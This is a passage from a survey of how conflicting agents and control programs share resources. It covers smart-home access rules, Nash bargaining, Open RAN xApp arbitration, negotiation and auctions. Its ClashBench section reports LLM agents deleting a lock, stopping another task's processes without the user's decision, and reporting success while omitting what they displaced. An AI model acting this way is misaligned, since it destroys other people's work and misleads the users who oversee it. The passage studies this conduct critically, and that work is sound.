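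The design also gives every agent permission to command every device, so that no access rule can block an emergency response. Only the privacy agent's prompt, the written instructions that the model receives, limits it to cameras and lights. Emergency response is a weak reason to give the maintenance agent access to the door locks, because Rangila and colleagues could give wide access to the safety agent alone, and the fixed emergency rule doesn't need the other agents.

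### Whether agents respect existing claims

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CLASHBENCH*, tested what language-model agents do when another task already holds a resource they need and they have the technical power to take it. Each case in ClashBench, their benchmark from September 2026, contains an existing task, a requested task and a resource that cannot serve both. If *C*(A) is the amount that the existing task uses, *C*(B) the amount that the requested task needs and *C*(R) the total, a capacity conflict exists when:

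*C*(A) + *C*(B) > *C*(R)

For resources that aren't measured by quantity, such as a lock or a network port, two claims conflict when they can't both be met. In one case, a user asks an agent to book a room for eight people and invite clients, but a recurring team meeting already occupies the only suitable room.

The benchmark has 268 cases covering 55 types of resource. Of the cases, 248 concern computer resources such as files, memory and graphics processors, and 20 concern everyday matters such as calendars, reservations and family cars. Xie and colleagues kept a case only if the requested task worked while the resource was free, ran into trouble while the existing task held it, and worked again once the resource was released. They also checked that the existing task was running properly and held the resource. These checks rule out cases in which the requested task fails for an unrelated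 reason.

The agent received an ordinary request and was not told whether it could disturb other work. It had the operating-system rights to inspect, change or stop the existing task, but it could not tell from them who owned the task. Xie and colleagues define the right behaviour as trying to complete the request without harming the existing task and, if that is impossible, explaining the conflict and letting the user decide.

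The tests covered 17 models and three programs that give a model its tools and carry out its commands: Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode. Not every model ran in every program, so there were 30 combinations.

#### How often agents took the resource

The successful preemption rate is the share of runs in which the requested task succeeded and the existing task failed a health check. Fixed scripts test for both outcomes. The deliberate interference rate is the share of runs in which the agent intentionally acted against the existing task or its resource, whether or not the attempt worked. A language model judges intent by reading the full record of the run.

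Without any extra instruction, agents deliberately interfered in 57.1% of runs, and the requested task displaced the existing one in 44.5%. The first figure is higher partly because some agents tried to interfere but failed to stop the existing task or complete the new one. Displacement can also happen without deliberate interference, when an agent completes its task and breaks the existing one by accident.

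The safest combination was Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, with deliberate interference in 31.6% of runs and displacement of the existing task in 25.2%. Qwen3.8-Max, also in Claude Code, had the highest rates, at 70.2% and 61.2%. Displacement occurred at least once in 203 of the 268 cases, so a few unusual cases can't explain the overall rate. In the everyday cases alone, the rate was 26.9%.

The type of claim made a large difference:

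| Type of claim | Example | Deliberate interference | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared state that any program can overwrite | Settings file | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| Lease or lock | Database write lock | 52.5% | 54.5% |
| Exclusive name or place | Network port, meeting room | 84.0% | 48.6% |
| Capacity that slows down under load | Processor time | 27.3% | 13.9% |
| Limited quota | Disk space, software licences | 51.0% | 46.5% |

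Locks and leases are meant to protect a claim, but the existing task lost out in more than half of those runs. In one run, the version-control program Git refused a command because another process held a lock. The agent wrote "Let me clear the lock file and try again", deleted the lock and took over. A lock file protects a task only if other programs respect it, and an agent with permission to delete the file can treat it as leftover clutter.

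#### Noticing a conflict and reporting it

Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs. They deliberately interfered in 68.5% of those runs, compared with 36.1% of the runs where they did not recognise it. Better detection alone would therefore not solve the problem.

In 65.6% of the runs in which the agent told the user about the conflict, it interfered before the user could decide. It stopped and left the decision to the user in only 19.4%. Some agents described their actions as mild. One suspended an existing task's processes, called this "less destructive" and resumed them later, but the task still lost processor time while they were suspended.

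Xie and colleagues also examined the final answers in runs where an agent had deliberately interfered and displaced the existing task. In 31.9% of these answers, the agent reported success without mentioning the conflict or what it had done about it. In one example, GPT-5.6-Sol stopped a model server that held about 130 gigabytes of graphics memory, started the requested training job and reported only that training was running. An agent's final answer is therefore an unreliable source for recording conflicts.

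Xie and colleagues call this "deceptive concealment", though their test establishes only the omission, not an intention to deceive. Even a vague statement that the agent had freed a resource counted as telling the user. But the test considered only the final answer, so an agent that mentioned the conflict in an earlier progress message could still count as concealing it.

#### What an instruction changes

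Xie and colleagues then repeated the tests with one of two added instructions. The first told the agent that it was working in a shared environment and should avoid affecting existing work. The second authorised it to stop local processes if necessary.

In matched runs, the protective instruction reduced deliberate interference by 6.9 percentage points and displacement by 5.9 points. Deliberate interference still occurred in 49.9% of all valid runs with this instruction, and displacement in 38.2%. The authorisation raised the two rates by 7.7 and 6.1 points. Both instructions mainly affected what agents did after recognising a conflict, and neither made agents much better at recognising one.

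The models in these averages responded very differently to the protective instruction. With Claude Sonnet 5, it cut deliberate interference over exclusive names and places from 61% to 20%, and over quotas from 18% to 1%. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the same program, interference over names and places fell only from 90% to 87%. The instruction eliminated Claude Sonnet 5's deliberate interference with locks in the tests, but 16% of those runs still displaced the existing task.

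The protective instruction had almost no effect on omissions. Of the successful displacements, 32.8% went unmentioned with the instruction and 32.1% without it.

#### How far the results reach

Xie and colleagues describe ClashBench as a stress test, and its rates do not estimate how often such incidents happen in practice. Every run contained a conflict, and the agents had broad permissions inside a sandbox, an isolated test environment on a single machine. A company might use a scheduler, set stricter permissions or have staff approve risky actions.

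Most cases ran only once for each combination and instruction. This matters more for detailed comparisons than for the overall rates, which draw on thousands of runs. For example, the same model made different interference decisions in Claude Code and OpenCode in 17.9% of matched cases. Some of these differences may be chance, because a language model can act differently when it repeats a task in the same program. Repeated runs would show how much of the difference comes from the program.

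The measures of deliberate interference and omissions are less certain than the displacement rate because they depend on the judgement of Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the 17 models under test. Manual checks of 50 random cases for each measure found the judge correct in 98% and 100% of them. That is reassuring, but larger checks by several people would be more convincing. The displacement rate of 44.5% is high enough to be a practical problem whatever the agents intended.

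### Enforced permissions and isolation

An enforced permission determines whether an agent's action works, whatever its instructions led it to try. For example, if an agent runs under a user account that may stop only its own processes, the operating system rejects a command to stop someone else's. In ClashBench, the operating system would have allowed that command.

Xie and colleagues recommend giving agents only the rights they need, using tools that take account of who owns a resource, and setting quotas. They also recommend isolating tasks from each other, taking snapshots so that an operator can restore lost work, and agreeing on procedures for handing over a resource. They did not test these measures, so although ClashBench shows that instructions are insufficient, it does not show how much each alternative would help.

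The right measure depends on what the systems are competing for. Separate working copies would have kept the agent from deleting the other task's Git lock. Separate network environments let two programs use the same port number without a collision. A disk quota prevents one task from filling the space that another needs. For a shared calendar, the booking service could let only a meeting's organiser cancel it, so an agent looking for a room would have to ask the organiser.

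HearthNet applies this principle to physical devices. Unlike S5-SHB, which gives every agent permanent access to every device, HearthNet only lets an agent propose a change until the root agent issues a lease. The adapter checks that lease without consulting a language model. Permissions can also depend on circumstances. *A customizable conflict resolution and attribute-based access control framework for multi-robot systems* (Salimi, Keramat and colleagues, 2025) combines conflict resolution with attribute-based access control, which grants or denies a request based on properties of the requester, the resource and the situation, such as a robot's role or location.

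Locks and permissions can enforce bad decisions. In HearthNet, a language model issues the leases, so a bad decision by the root agent still produces a valid lease. Zhan and colleagues assume that agents may crash but do not attack the system. Permissions may also be too broad. An agent that has to restart a web server needs the right to stop it, and could do so at a bad moment. Janz and colleagues point out that no set of permissions and prohibitions covers every situation. Two agents may each stay within their permissions and still undo each other's work, as with the antenna tilt and the power-saving function.

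Isolation also can't create more of a scarce resource. If two training jobs need the only graphics processor, a strict permission keeps the first one running and makes the second wait, even if the second is far more urgent. A precedence rule can let the second job go first, but only if the operator has ranked the jobs in advance.

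## Calculating a compromise from the agents' utilities

An arbiter that knows every agent's utility can look for a setting between two conflicting requests instead of applying a precedence rule. It predicts each agent's utility at every possible setting, combines the predictions for each setting into a score, and applies the setting with the best score. Agents that keep their utilities private have to negotiate, but when the arbiter knows the utilities, the main question is how to combine them.

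### Three rules for choosing a setting

Suppose agents A and B share a control, such as the transmission power of a base station, that the arbiter can set to any value *x* from 0 to 1. Agent A improves coverage, and its utility is *x*. Agent B saves energy, and its utility is 1 − *x*², so B loses little from the first increases in power and more from later ones.

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome makes one agent better off without making another worse off. In this example, every setting from 0 to 1 is Pareto efficient, because any change that helps A harms B. The test rules out waste, such as a faulty mode that uses more power and also reduces coverage, but it can't choose among the remaining settings. Three common rules can:

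- **Weighted sum:** multiply each utility by a weight, add the results and choose the setting with the highest total.
- **Nash bargaining product:** subtract from each agent's utility what it would get in the fallback outcome, then multiply these gains and choose the setting with the highest product.
- **Max-min:** choose the setting at which the worst-off agent has the highest utility.

With equal weights and fallbacks of zero, the rules choose similar settings:

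| Rule | What it maximises | Choice of *x* | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | *x* + (1 − *x*²) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Nash product | *x*(1 − *x*²) | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.667 |
| Max-min | The smaller of *x* and 1 − *x*² | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

The choices become much more different if A's developer starts scoring coverage from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 1, even though coverage itself hasn't changed. The sum becomes 4*x* + 1 − *x*², which is highest at *x* = 1, where B's score is 0. The max-min choice drops to 0.236, because A's score now equals B's at a much lower setting. The Nash choice stays at 0.577, because multiplying every product by 4 doesn't change which one is largest.

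The Nash choice depends on the fallbacks. If A would get 0.4 on its original scale without an agreement, the product becomes (*x* − 0.4)(1 − *x*²), and the choice moves to about 0.726. B's utility falls from 0.667 to 0.473. This shift is reasonable if A could get 0.4 without B's cooperation, but if A's true fallback is zero, A gains by overstating it. An arbiter should measure the fallbacks itself where it can, for example by recording how the network performs at its default power.

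The mathematician John Nash derived the product in 1950 from four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the outcome is Pareto efficient.
- **Symmetry:** if the agents' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- **Independence of scale:** changing the units or zero point of an agent's utility does not change the outcome.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing options that the rule did not choose does not change its choice.

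Nash proved that only the product satisfies all four, assuming that the agents can mix outcomes, for instance by drawing lots between two settings. The sum and max-min both violate independence of scale. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) explains that later work reached the same solution by modeling rational agents who take turns making offers.

The fourth axiom is the most disputed. Suppose a fault makes every setting above 0.577 unavailable. The Nash choice is still 0.577, which is now A's best available outcome, while B still gives up a third of its maximum. Critics argue that A should be entitled to less when its best options disappear.

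### The Nash product among xApps

Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2023), in *Conflict Management in the Near-RT-RIC of Open RAN*, applied these ideas to xApps. When two xApps conflict over a parameter, a controller asks each for the range of values it can accept. It then goes through sample values in the combined range and asks each xApp to predict its own performance at each one. To make the predictions comparable, the controller converts them to a scale from 0 to 10:

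*u* = 10 × (performance − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

If an xApp has several performance measures, its score is the average of their scores. For each candidate value, the controller multiplies the xApps' scores, and it applies the value with the highest product. A score of zero means the worst performance listed in the controller's database. The method therefore treats this worst case as every xApp's fallback, even if the network would do better at its default setting.

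When the operator gives the xApps different weights, Wadud and colleagues replace the product with what they call the Eisenberg–Gale solution. In economics, the Eisenberg–Gale method maximises a weighted sum of the logarithms of the utilities:

*w*₁ log *u*₁ + *w*₂ log *u*₂ + …

With equal weights, this gives the same choice as a Nash product with zero fallbacks, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. But Wadud and colleagues dropped the logarithms from the formula, so their version is an ordinary weighted sum. If A has a weight of two-thirds in the worked example, the version with logarithms gives *x* = 0.707, where B's utility is 0.5, while the weighted sum gives *x* = 1, where B's utility is 0.

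The researchers tested their controller only on artificial performance curves for four xApps. They acknowledge that these tests don't establish whether the controller would work in a real network, and that resolving a conflict among many xApps could take too long.

### QACM and minimum service levels

A high product or sum can still leave an xApp below the performance its users need. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2024), in *QACM*, therefore added a minimum service level for each xApp. QACM stands for "QoS-aware conflict mitigation", where QoS is quality of service. It chooses the parameter value with the lowest cost:

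cost = 1000 × (*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + …) − (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + …)²

Here *d* is the amount by which an xApp misses its service level, or 0 if it meets that level, and *s* is 1 if the xApp meets the level and 0 otherwise. The weights *w* add up to 1.

Suppose A needs a utility of at least 0.6 in the worked example and B needs at least 0.5. The Nash choice of 0.577 is too low for A, but any setting from 0.6 to 0.707 satisfies both. If A needs 0.8 instead, no setting satisfies both. With equal weights, QACM then chooses 0.707, which gives B exactly its minimum and leaves A 0.093 short. QACM can therefore miss its service levels, even though they are called minimums.

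In practice, QACM mostly minimises the weighted shortfall, although its stated aim is to satisfy as many xApps as possible. The number of satisfied xApps has little influence in the formula. With two xApps, the squared term adds at most 4 points, while an average shortfall of 0.01 subtracts 10.

#### Tests on artificial conflicts

In one test, one xApp performed best when a parameter was 18 and another when it was 25. Maximizing the Nash product set the parameter to about 23, where only the first xApp met its service level. QACM set it to about 27, where both did. That value is unlikely to be Pareto efficient, because the second xApp performs best at 25 and the first probably also does better there than at 27, since 25 is closer to 18. QACM can produce such a result because its formula doesn't count performance above the minimum. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, QACM set the parameter to 25,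 where both xApps also met their service levels.

Another test may have put the Nash product at an unfair disadvantage. For QACM, Wadud and colleagues converted utilities to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a result lies above or below the average. Below-average results get negative scores, and two negative scores multiply to a positive number. This may be why, in a conflict among three xApps, the Nash product chose the value that was best for one of them and left the other two below their service levels. A standard Nash calculation excludes settings that leave an agent below its fallback, so two bad results could not raise the product.

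A compromise can also create a new conflict. After QACM resolved the first conflict with a value of 27, another xApp fell below its service level. When the controller included that xApp with equal weight, QACM still returned 27 and the xApp remained unsatisfied. When the operator gave it a weight of 0.7, QACM returned 18, which satisfied it but left one of the original two unsatisfied.

#### Tests in simulated networks

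Wadud and colleagues also simulated two base stations with ten users. An energy-saving xApp requested a transmission power of 6 dBm, and a coverage xApp requested 40 dBm. Each increase of 10 dBm means ten times the power.

| Weights | Method | Chosen power | Throughput against target | Energy use against limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Nash product | 6 dBm | 39% below | 142% below |
| Equal | QACM | 15 dBm | 3% below | At the limit |
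| 0.9 for coverage | Weighted sum | 40 dBm | 200% above | 256% above |
| 0.9 for coverage | QACM | 16 dBm | 3% above | 5% above |

QACM came much closer to both targets. But the percentages are hard to interpret, since nothing can use 142% less energy than a limit. They probably refer to the normalised scores, and if so, the throughput figures may not describe actual download speeds either. The simulation also ran without a network controller.

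In a later simulation with four base stations and 100 users, Wadud and colleagues tested QACM on a single conflict, between the energy-saving xApp and one that prevents failed handovers. Over 500 runs, QACM reduced lost connections by about 17% and handovers by about 2.2%, compared with a network that applied the latest request. The network was also about twice as energy-efficient with QACM as when either xApp had fixed priority.

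*Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, a paper by other researchers, compares a QACM-style rule with their own method in a simulation of seven cells. Each power setting was scored by throughput minus a weighted penalty for energy use. The QACM-style rule met every service target, while their method met 74%. But the QACM-style rule fell short of the best possible score by 4.6% of the range between the best and worst scores, compared with 1.7% for their method. Neither result is strong evidence about QACM, because always granting the energy-saving request produced the same figures. The targets favoured low power so strongly that no compromise was necessary.

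The same simulation shows why an arbiter shouldn't simply pick a power level between the two requests. Throughput was steady at low power, dropped about three-quarters of the way to the higher request, and partly recovered near the top. A compromise in that dip would give users less throughput than either xApp's request.

### Uncertain predictions and the cost of intervening

All these methods rely on predictions of how each xApp will perform. Cinemre and colleagues object that QACM assumes reliable predictions, which are hard to make in a changing network. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, from the QACM researchers, addresses this problem by measuring past prediction errors and using them to set a safety margin, such as one large enough to cover 95% of those errors.

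The operator also sets a minimum, such as a signal strength of −95 dBm. When two requests conflict, the system has three options:

- If the predicted signal would meet the minimum even after subtracting the margin, it lets both requests through.
- If the signal would miss the minimum even after adding the margin, it reduces or blocks the harmful request.
- Otherwise, it holds back the harmful request and waits for new measurements, up to a time limit.

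Suppose the signal is at −92.5 dBm, the margin is 3.36 decibels, and the time limit has passed. The coverage xApp requests 1 decibel more power, and the energy-saving xApp requests 1 decibel less. With the increase alone, the cautious prediction is −92.5 + 1 − 3.36 = −94.86 dBm, which is 0.14 decibels above the minimum. The system therefore allows 14% of the requested reduction.

In a simulation with 13 base stations and 117 devices, this approach reduced unnecessary interventions by 30%. Energy efficiency was the same as with fixed priority and 2.6% better than with no conflict handling. The safety margin is valid only while new prediction errors resemble past ones, so it could be too small during an unusual event, such as a storm or a stadium concert.

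Even an accurate compromise may not be worth making. In *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN*, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026) reduce the expected benefit of intervening by a penalty that includes computation, extra messages, delay and disruption to other control programs. In 30 simulated runs with an average of 118 conflicts each, their system postponed a decision in 66.8% of cases, intervened in 19.8% and did nothing in 13.4%. It used QACM for 60.8% of its interventions.

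The paper highlights a net benefit of 0.132 per intervention, 3.9 times that of intervening in every conflict. But the system intervened only in the most promising cases, which raises this average. Averaged over all conflicts, its net benefit was 0.027, less than the 0.034 from always intervening. A simple rule that intervened whenever the expected benefit exceeded the cost did best, at 0.047, so by the researchers' own measure their system intervened too rarely. The researchers also calculated these benefits from a formula whose coefficients they calibrated in simulation, not from measurements of what users experienced.

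### Distributed constraint optimisation

The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of agents and parameters. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* estimates that 20 xApps sharing five parameters create about 10,000 possible clashes to check in every control cycle. Finding a compromise takes further computation. If QACM tests 100 values of one parameter for five xApps, it needs 500 predictions. Testing every combination of values for two such parameters takes 50,000 predictions.

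Distributed constraint optimisation divides the search among the agents. Each agent controls one or more variables, such as the start time of a machine, and each variable has a list of possible values. Cost functions assign a number to combinations of values, and each function usually involves only a few agents. The agents look for the combination with the lowest total cost by exchanging messages with others that share their cost functions.

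Suppose machines A, B and C can each run early or late. Running late costs A 2 points, B 4 and C 1. A and B share a circuit, and running at the same time costs 5 points. B and C share another circuit, where running together costs 3. One way to find the best schedule is:

1. A calculates its lowest cost for each of B's options. If B runs early, A does best to run late, at a cost of 2. If B runs late, A can run early for free. A sends B the numbers 2 and 0.
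2. C does the same and sends B the numbers 1 and 0.
3. B adds its own costs. Running early costs 0 + 2 + 1 = 3, and running late costs 4 + 0 + 0 = 4. B chooses to run early and informs A and C, which both run late.

The agents have found the best of eight schedules, although none of them knows all the costs. With 20 machines and ten start times, there are 10²⁰ schedules, but if the machines form a chain like this one, each message still contains only ten numbers. Messages can be much larger when many agents are connected in loops. A message that has to cover every combination of start times for six other machines contains a million numbers.

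Faster methods are not guaranteed to find the best solution. For example, each agent can keep changing its own value while this lowers the total cost. Suppose the machines start with B running late and the other two early, at a total cost of 4. Any single change would make the schedule worse, so the agents stop there. All three would have to change at once to reach the best schedule, which has a total cost of 3.

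This approach usually adds up the agents' penalties, so it is as sensitive to scale as a weighted sum. If A reports that running late carries a penalty of 20 points instead of 2, B's calculation favours B running late, and A gets to run early without giving anything up in return. Dividing the calculation among agents saves computation but doesn't make their figures more trustworthy.

### Objections to calculated compromises

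Critics object that different agents' utilities may not be comparable. An arbiter that combines download speed and dropped calls into one score needs to know how much extra speed makes up for a dropped call, and normalising the figures only hides that judgement. On a scale from 0 to 10, a speed of 100 megabits per second scores 5 if the recorded range is 0 to 200. If someone raises the maximum to 400, the same speed scores 2.5, although users notice no difference.

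If one company owns both agents, it can set an exchange rate between their utilities, for example by deciding how much it would pay to prevent a dropped call. The Nash product needs no such rate, but it ignores how important each gain is. It treats halving a game's download speed like halving the capacity for emergency calls, if each halves the affected agent's gain over its fallback. Service levels also need no exchange rate while the arbiter can meet all of them, because the operator can state each one in its own unit. When the arbiter can't meet them all, it has to compare shortfalls measured in different units.

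Another objection is that weights hide policy choices. In the worked example, raising A's weight from a half to two-thirds moves the weighted sum's choice from *x* = 0.5 to *x* = 1, a seemingly small change that leaves B with nothing. Similarly, in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, the best transmission power fell from about 29 dBm (0.8 watts) at an energy weight of 0.1 to about 0.2 watts at a weight of 1 and 0.01 watts at a weight of 5. An engineer who sets this weight in a configuration file is deciding how strong a signal the cell sends.

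Defenders can answer that every method involves such a choice, since equal weights and priority lists are also policies, and that people can at least inspect and challenge a written weight. But a manager who sees only "energy weight: 1" can't judge what it means for users. The operator would need to show the coverage and energy use that several different weights produce. In QACM's design, a supervising program also adjusts the weights to the state of the network, so the balance between agents can shift without anyone deciding on that particular change.

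The most serious objection is that some duties should not be traded against other goals. Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain in comfort can justify cutting power to a smoke alarm. Max-min protects the agent with the lowest utility, which may not be the one with the most important duty. The usual reply is to treat such duties as constraints, which rule out any setting that violates them before the arbiter calculates a compromise. In distributed constraint optimisation, a violation can have an infinite cost. QACM's service levels don't offer this protection, because the compromise can still leave an agent below its level if the other agents have enough weight.

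Sometimes no setting satisfies every constraint. The system in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* then applies a safe action that the operator chose in advance, and records the case. Predictions are also never certain, so the operator must decide how often a violation is acceptable. Lowering this tolerance from 5% to 1% requires a larger safety margin and blocks more energy savings. The operator is still trading energy against reliable coverage, but the tolerance stays the same however much one agent would gain from a larger risk.

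## Negotiation, markets and structured argument between agents

Agents can negotiate even if their owners refuse to reveal the agents' utility functions, which could expose costs, customers or plans. The agents exchange offers, each giving way on some points, until both accept the same plan or time runs out. An offer reveals something about an agent's objective, but much less than its full utility function would.

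### Two early models

The computer scientist Reid Smith published the Contract Net in 1980 as a way for computers to share out work:

1. A manager agent announces a task, the conditions a bidder must meet and a deadline for bids.
2. Agents with spare capacity reply with bids, such as the time they would need.
3. The manager awards the task to the best bidder.
4. The winner does the work and reports the result. It can also split the task and announce the parts as a manager itself.

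Bidders don't have to explain their bids, so their methods and workload stay private. But Smith designed the protocol for computers working on a common problem, and nothing in it stops a self-interested agent from promising more than it can deliver. It is also only a way to choose who should do a job. A manager could use it to find the cheapest battery to discharge, but not to decide whether to discharge one at all.

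The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had proposed a rule for concessions in 1930, in a study of wage bargaining. Each side calculates a risk limit, the highest chance of a breakdown at which it would still rather insist on its own offer than accept the other's:

risk limit = (utility of own offer − utility of other's offer) / (utility of own offer − utility of fallback outcome)

The side with the lower limit concedes next. In the earlier example of a base station's transmission power *x*, agent A's utility is *x*, agent B's is 1 − *x*², and both fallbacks are zero. Suppose A offers 0.9 and B offers 0.3:

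- A: (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.9 = 0.67
- B: (0.91 − 0.19) / 0.91 = 0.79

A concedes, say to 0.8. The limits are now 0.63 for A and 0.60 for B, so B concedes next. If the agents keep their concessions small, they end up close to 0.577, the setting with the highest Nash product. John Harsanyi showed in 1956 that Zeuthen's rule generally leads there.

To apply Zeuthen's rule, however, each agent must know the other's utilities. If these are private, the agents have to rely on each other's claims, and B can make A concede by overstating its own risk limit.

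### The power-grid experiment

In April 2026, Poudel and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory published a test of three ways to negotiate without revealing objectives. They used the conflict over batteries and diesel generators between the cost agent and the power-cut agent, which they call the resilience agent. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, negotiated for each agent. It could use one tool to find the best settings for its agent's objective. With another, it chose how far to move towards the current compromise, and the tool found the way to move that far with the least harm to that objective. The other side saw only the proposed settings and a public message.

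The test covered one evening hour. The cost agent wanted 600 kilowatts from the diesel generators and 337.5 from the batteries. The power-cut agent wanted no diesel and wanted to charge the batteries at 337.5 kilowatts. The midpoint was 300 kilowatts of diesel with idle batteries. Poudel and colleagues ran 20 trials of each method:

- **Direct negotiation:** the two agents exchange offers.
- **Mediator:** a third language-model agent collects the offers and proposes compromises, giving more weight to an agent that gives way.
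- **Fixed procedure:** an ordinary program calculates each compromise with a formula. If the agents haven't agreed after ten rounds, the last compromise takes effect.

In one direct negotiation, the agents agreed after five rounds to use no diesel and discharge the batteries at 235 kilowatts. The cost agent gave up the generators but kept 70% of the battery power it wanted. The power-cut agent minimises the combined output of generators and batteries, which was 235 kilowatts instead of 300 at the midpoint. Both agents did better than at the midpoint because they cared about the devices to different degrees.

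Poudel and colleagues scored each outcome from 0, an agent's worst result, to 1, its best. These are the averages:

| Method | Cost agent | Power-cut agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Midpoint | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

All three methods beat the midpoint, though the cost agent gained almost nothing from the mediator. Direct negotiation was better than the fixed procedure for both agents.

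Poudel and colleagues conclude that more structure makes outcomes fairer and more consistent, but less Pareto efficient. The averages don't show the gain in fairness, because the difference between the agents was as large under the fixed procedure as in direct negotiation, and larger with the mediator.

The researchers judged the fairness of each trial separately, by how close it came to an equal loss for both agents. Averages can hide unfair trials. If the cost agent scores 0.9 and the power-cut agent 0.3 in one trial, and the scores are reversed in the next, both agents average 0.6 even though each trial was lopsided. Direct negotiation may have produced such swings, since its results varied the most.

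The paper shows the individual trials only as points on a chart and gives no figures for their spread, so the claim is hard to check. The typical difference within a trial can't be smaller than the difference between the averages, so it was at least 0.12 with the mediator. The mediator was fairer only if the typical difference under direct negotiation was larger still. The difference between the averages matters more for agents that conflict every evening, because they can make up for a bad result the next day, while the difference within a trial matters more for agents that negotiate only once.

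The experiment covers one hour on one simulated grid, with invented prices and demand, so it can't establish which method is better in general.

### When giving way earns nothing

The fixed procedure gives each agent a weight and takes the weighted average of the offers as the next compromise. All weights start at 1. After that:

weight = (distance from the agent's opening offer to the last compromise) / (distance from its current offer to the last compromise)

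An agent that has halved its distance to the compromise therefore gets a weight of 2. Poudel and colleagues intend this to reward flexibility, but it has no effect when two agents disagree about a single device. The following derivation is my own.

Let *m* be the midpoint between the opening offers and *D* the distance from each opening offer to *m*. Agent A now offers *m* + *a* and agent B offers *m* − *b*, where *a* and *b* are greater than 0 and at most *D*. Their weights are *D*/*a* and *D*/*b*, so the next compromise is:

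[(*D*/*a*)(*m* + *a*) + (*D*/*b*)(*m* − *b*)] / (*D*/*a* + *D*/*b*) = *m* + (*D* − *D*) / (*D*/*a* + *D*/*b*) = *m*

The compromise stays at the midpoint of the opening offers in every round unless an agent concedes past that point, in which case it moves against that agent. Suppose A opens at +100 kilowatts and B at −100. If A concedes to +20 and B stays put, A's weight is 5 and the compromise is (5 × 20 − 100) / 6 = 0. A plain average would be −40, so the weight protects A from losing ground, but A gains nothing by conceding. If A offers exactly 0, the procedure ends there.

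With two devices, the weights can reward a concession. In this example, all settings are measured from the midpoint. The cost agent opens at +100 for both a generator and a battery, while the power-cut agent opens at −100 for both and stays there. If the cost agent moves to 0 on the generator and stays at +100 on the battery, its weight rises to 1.41. The compromise becomes −41 for the generator and +17 for the battery, compared with −50 and 0 under a plain average. If the cost agent instead halves both demands, the compromise stays at the midpoint. The weights therefore reward a concession only when there are several devices and the agent concedes more on some than on others.

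The formula also favours exaggeration. If A opens at +140 instead of +100, the midpoint moves from 0 to +20, and with a single device it stays there. Poudel and colleagues instructed their agents to open with the settings that were best for them, but an agent from another company might exaggerate. Language-model negotiators may also respond to figures that should not matter. *SoK* (2026), a review of trading and payment systems for agents, cites experiments in which such agents were sensitive to how sellers described goods and to anchors, which are opening figures that pull later offers towards them.

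### Setting a price

A market discourages agents from exaggerating their needs, because an agent that claims to need a resource badly may have to pay for it. In the simplest version, an arbiter raises the price of a resource until the remaining requests fit its capacity. The currency can be virtual. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes a system from Harvard's Kempner Institute in which AI agents bid for the chance to act and earn or lose virtual money according to what they contribute.

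Economists have designed auctions in which an agent does best by bidding its true value. The best known is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, in which each winner pays the amount that the other agents lose because it took part. Suppose three agents each want one of two slots on a graphics processor, and they value a slot at 10, 7 and 4. The agents that bid 10 and 7 win. Each pays 4, because the third agent would have gained 4 if that winner had stayed away. A winner can't lower its price by bidding less, and would risk losing the slot.

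A bidder acting alone can do no better than bid truthfully in a sealed VCG auction, but *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that whether language-model agents did so depended on the model. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) lists two further weaknesses of truthful auctions: bidders can collude, and they have to trust the auctioneer, who could invent a bid to raise the price. The paper argues for first-price auctions, where winners pay what they bid. Agents then bid below their true values, so the resource may not go to the agent that values it most. If their values are private and independent, however, theorists have proved that the equilibrium outcome is worth at least 86.5% of the best possible one.

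Private information also limits what any market can do for two agents. Suppose the cost agent could pay the power-cut agent to let a battery discharge. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) restates a theorem that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983. When each side's value is private, no mechanism can guarantee that:

- the two sides trade whenever both could gain
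- neither side loses by taking part
- nobody outside has to subsidise the deal

The designer has to give up one of these. In practice, some deals that would help both agents will fail.

Money also brings back the problem of weights. If a company gives its agents virtual budgets, the agent with the larger budget wins more often, whether or not its duty is more important.

#### Trees and tangles

Many agents need services that depend on other services. A captioning service, for example, may need speech recognition, which needs a processor. Lovén et al. (2026), in *Autonomic Federated-Market Orchestration for the Edge-Cloud Continuum*, explain when prices can coordinate such a network. For each component, they take the group of final services that depend on it. If every two groups are either separate or nested, as they always are in a tree, the best allocation can be found by accepting requests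 in order of value and skipping any that no longer fit.

Suppose two machines can each take one job. Speech recognition runs on machine 1 and image recognition runs on machine 2, and each is worth 4. Captioning is worth 5. If captioning runs only on machine 1, the rule accepts captioning and image recognition, for the best possible total of 9. If captioning needs both machines, the groups overlap without nesting. The rule then accepts captioning alone, for a total of 5, although the other two jobs together are worth 8.

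Truthful bidding fails in the same case. The captioning agent wins a job worth 5 to it but has to pay 8, the value that the other agents lost because of it. It would have done better to bid 3 and lose. An auctioneer could avoid this by finding the best allocation, but that can take too long to be practical in a large, highly interconnected network.

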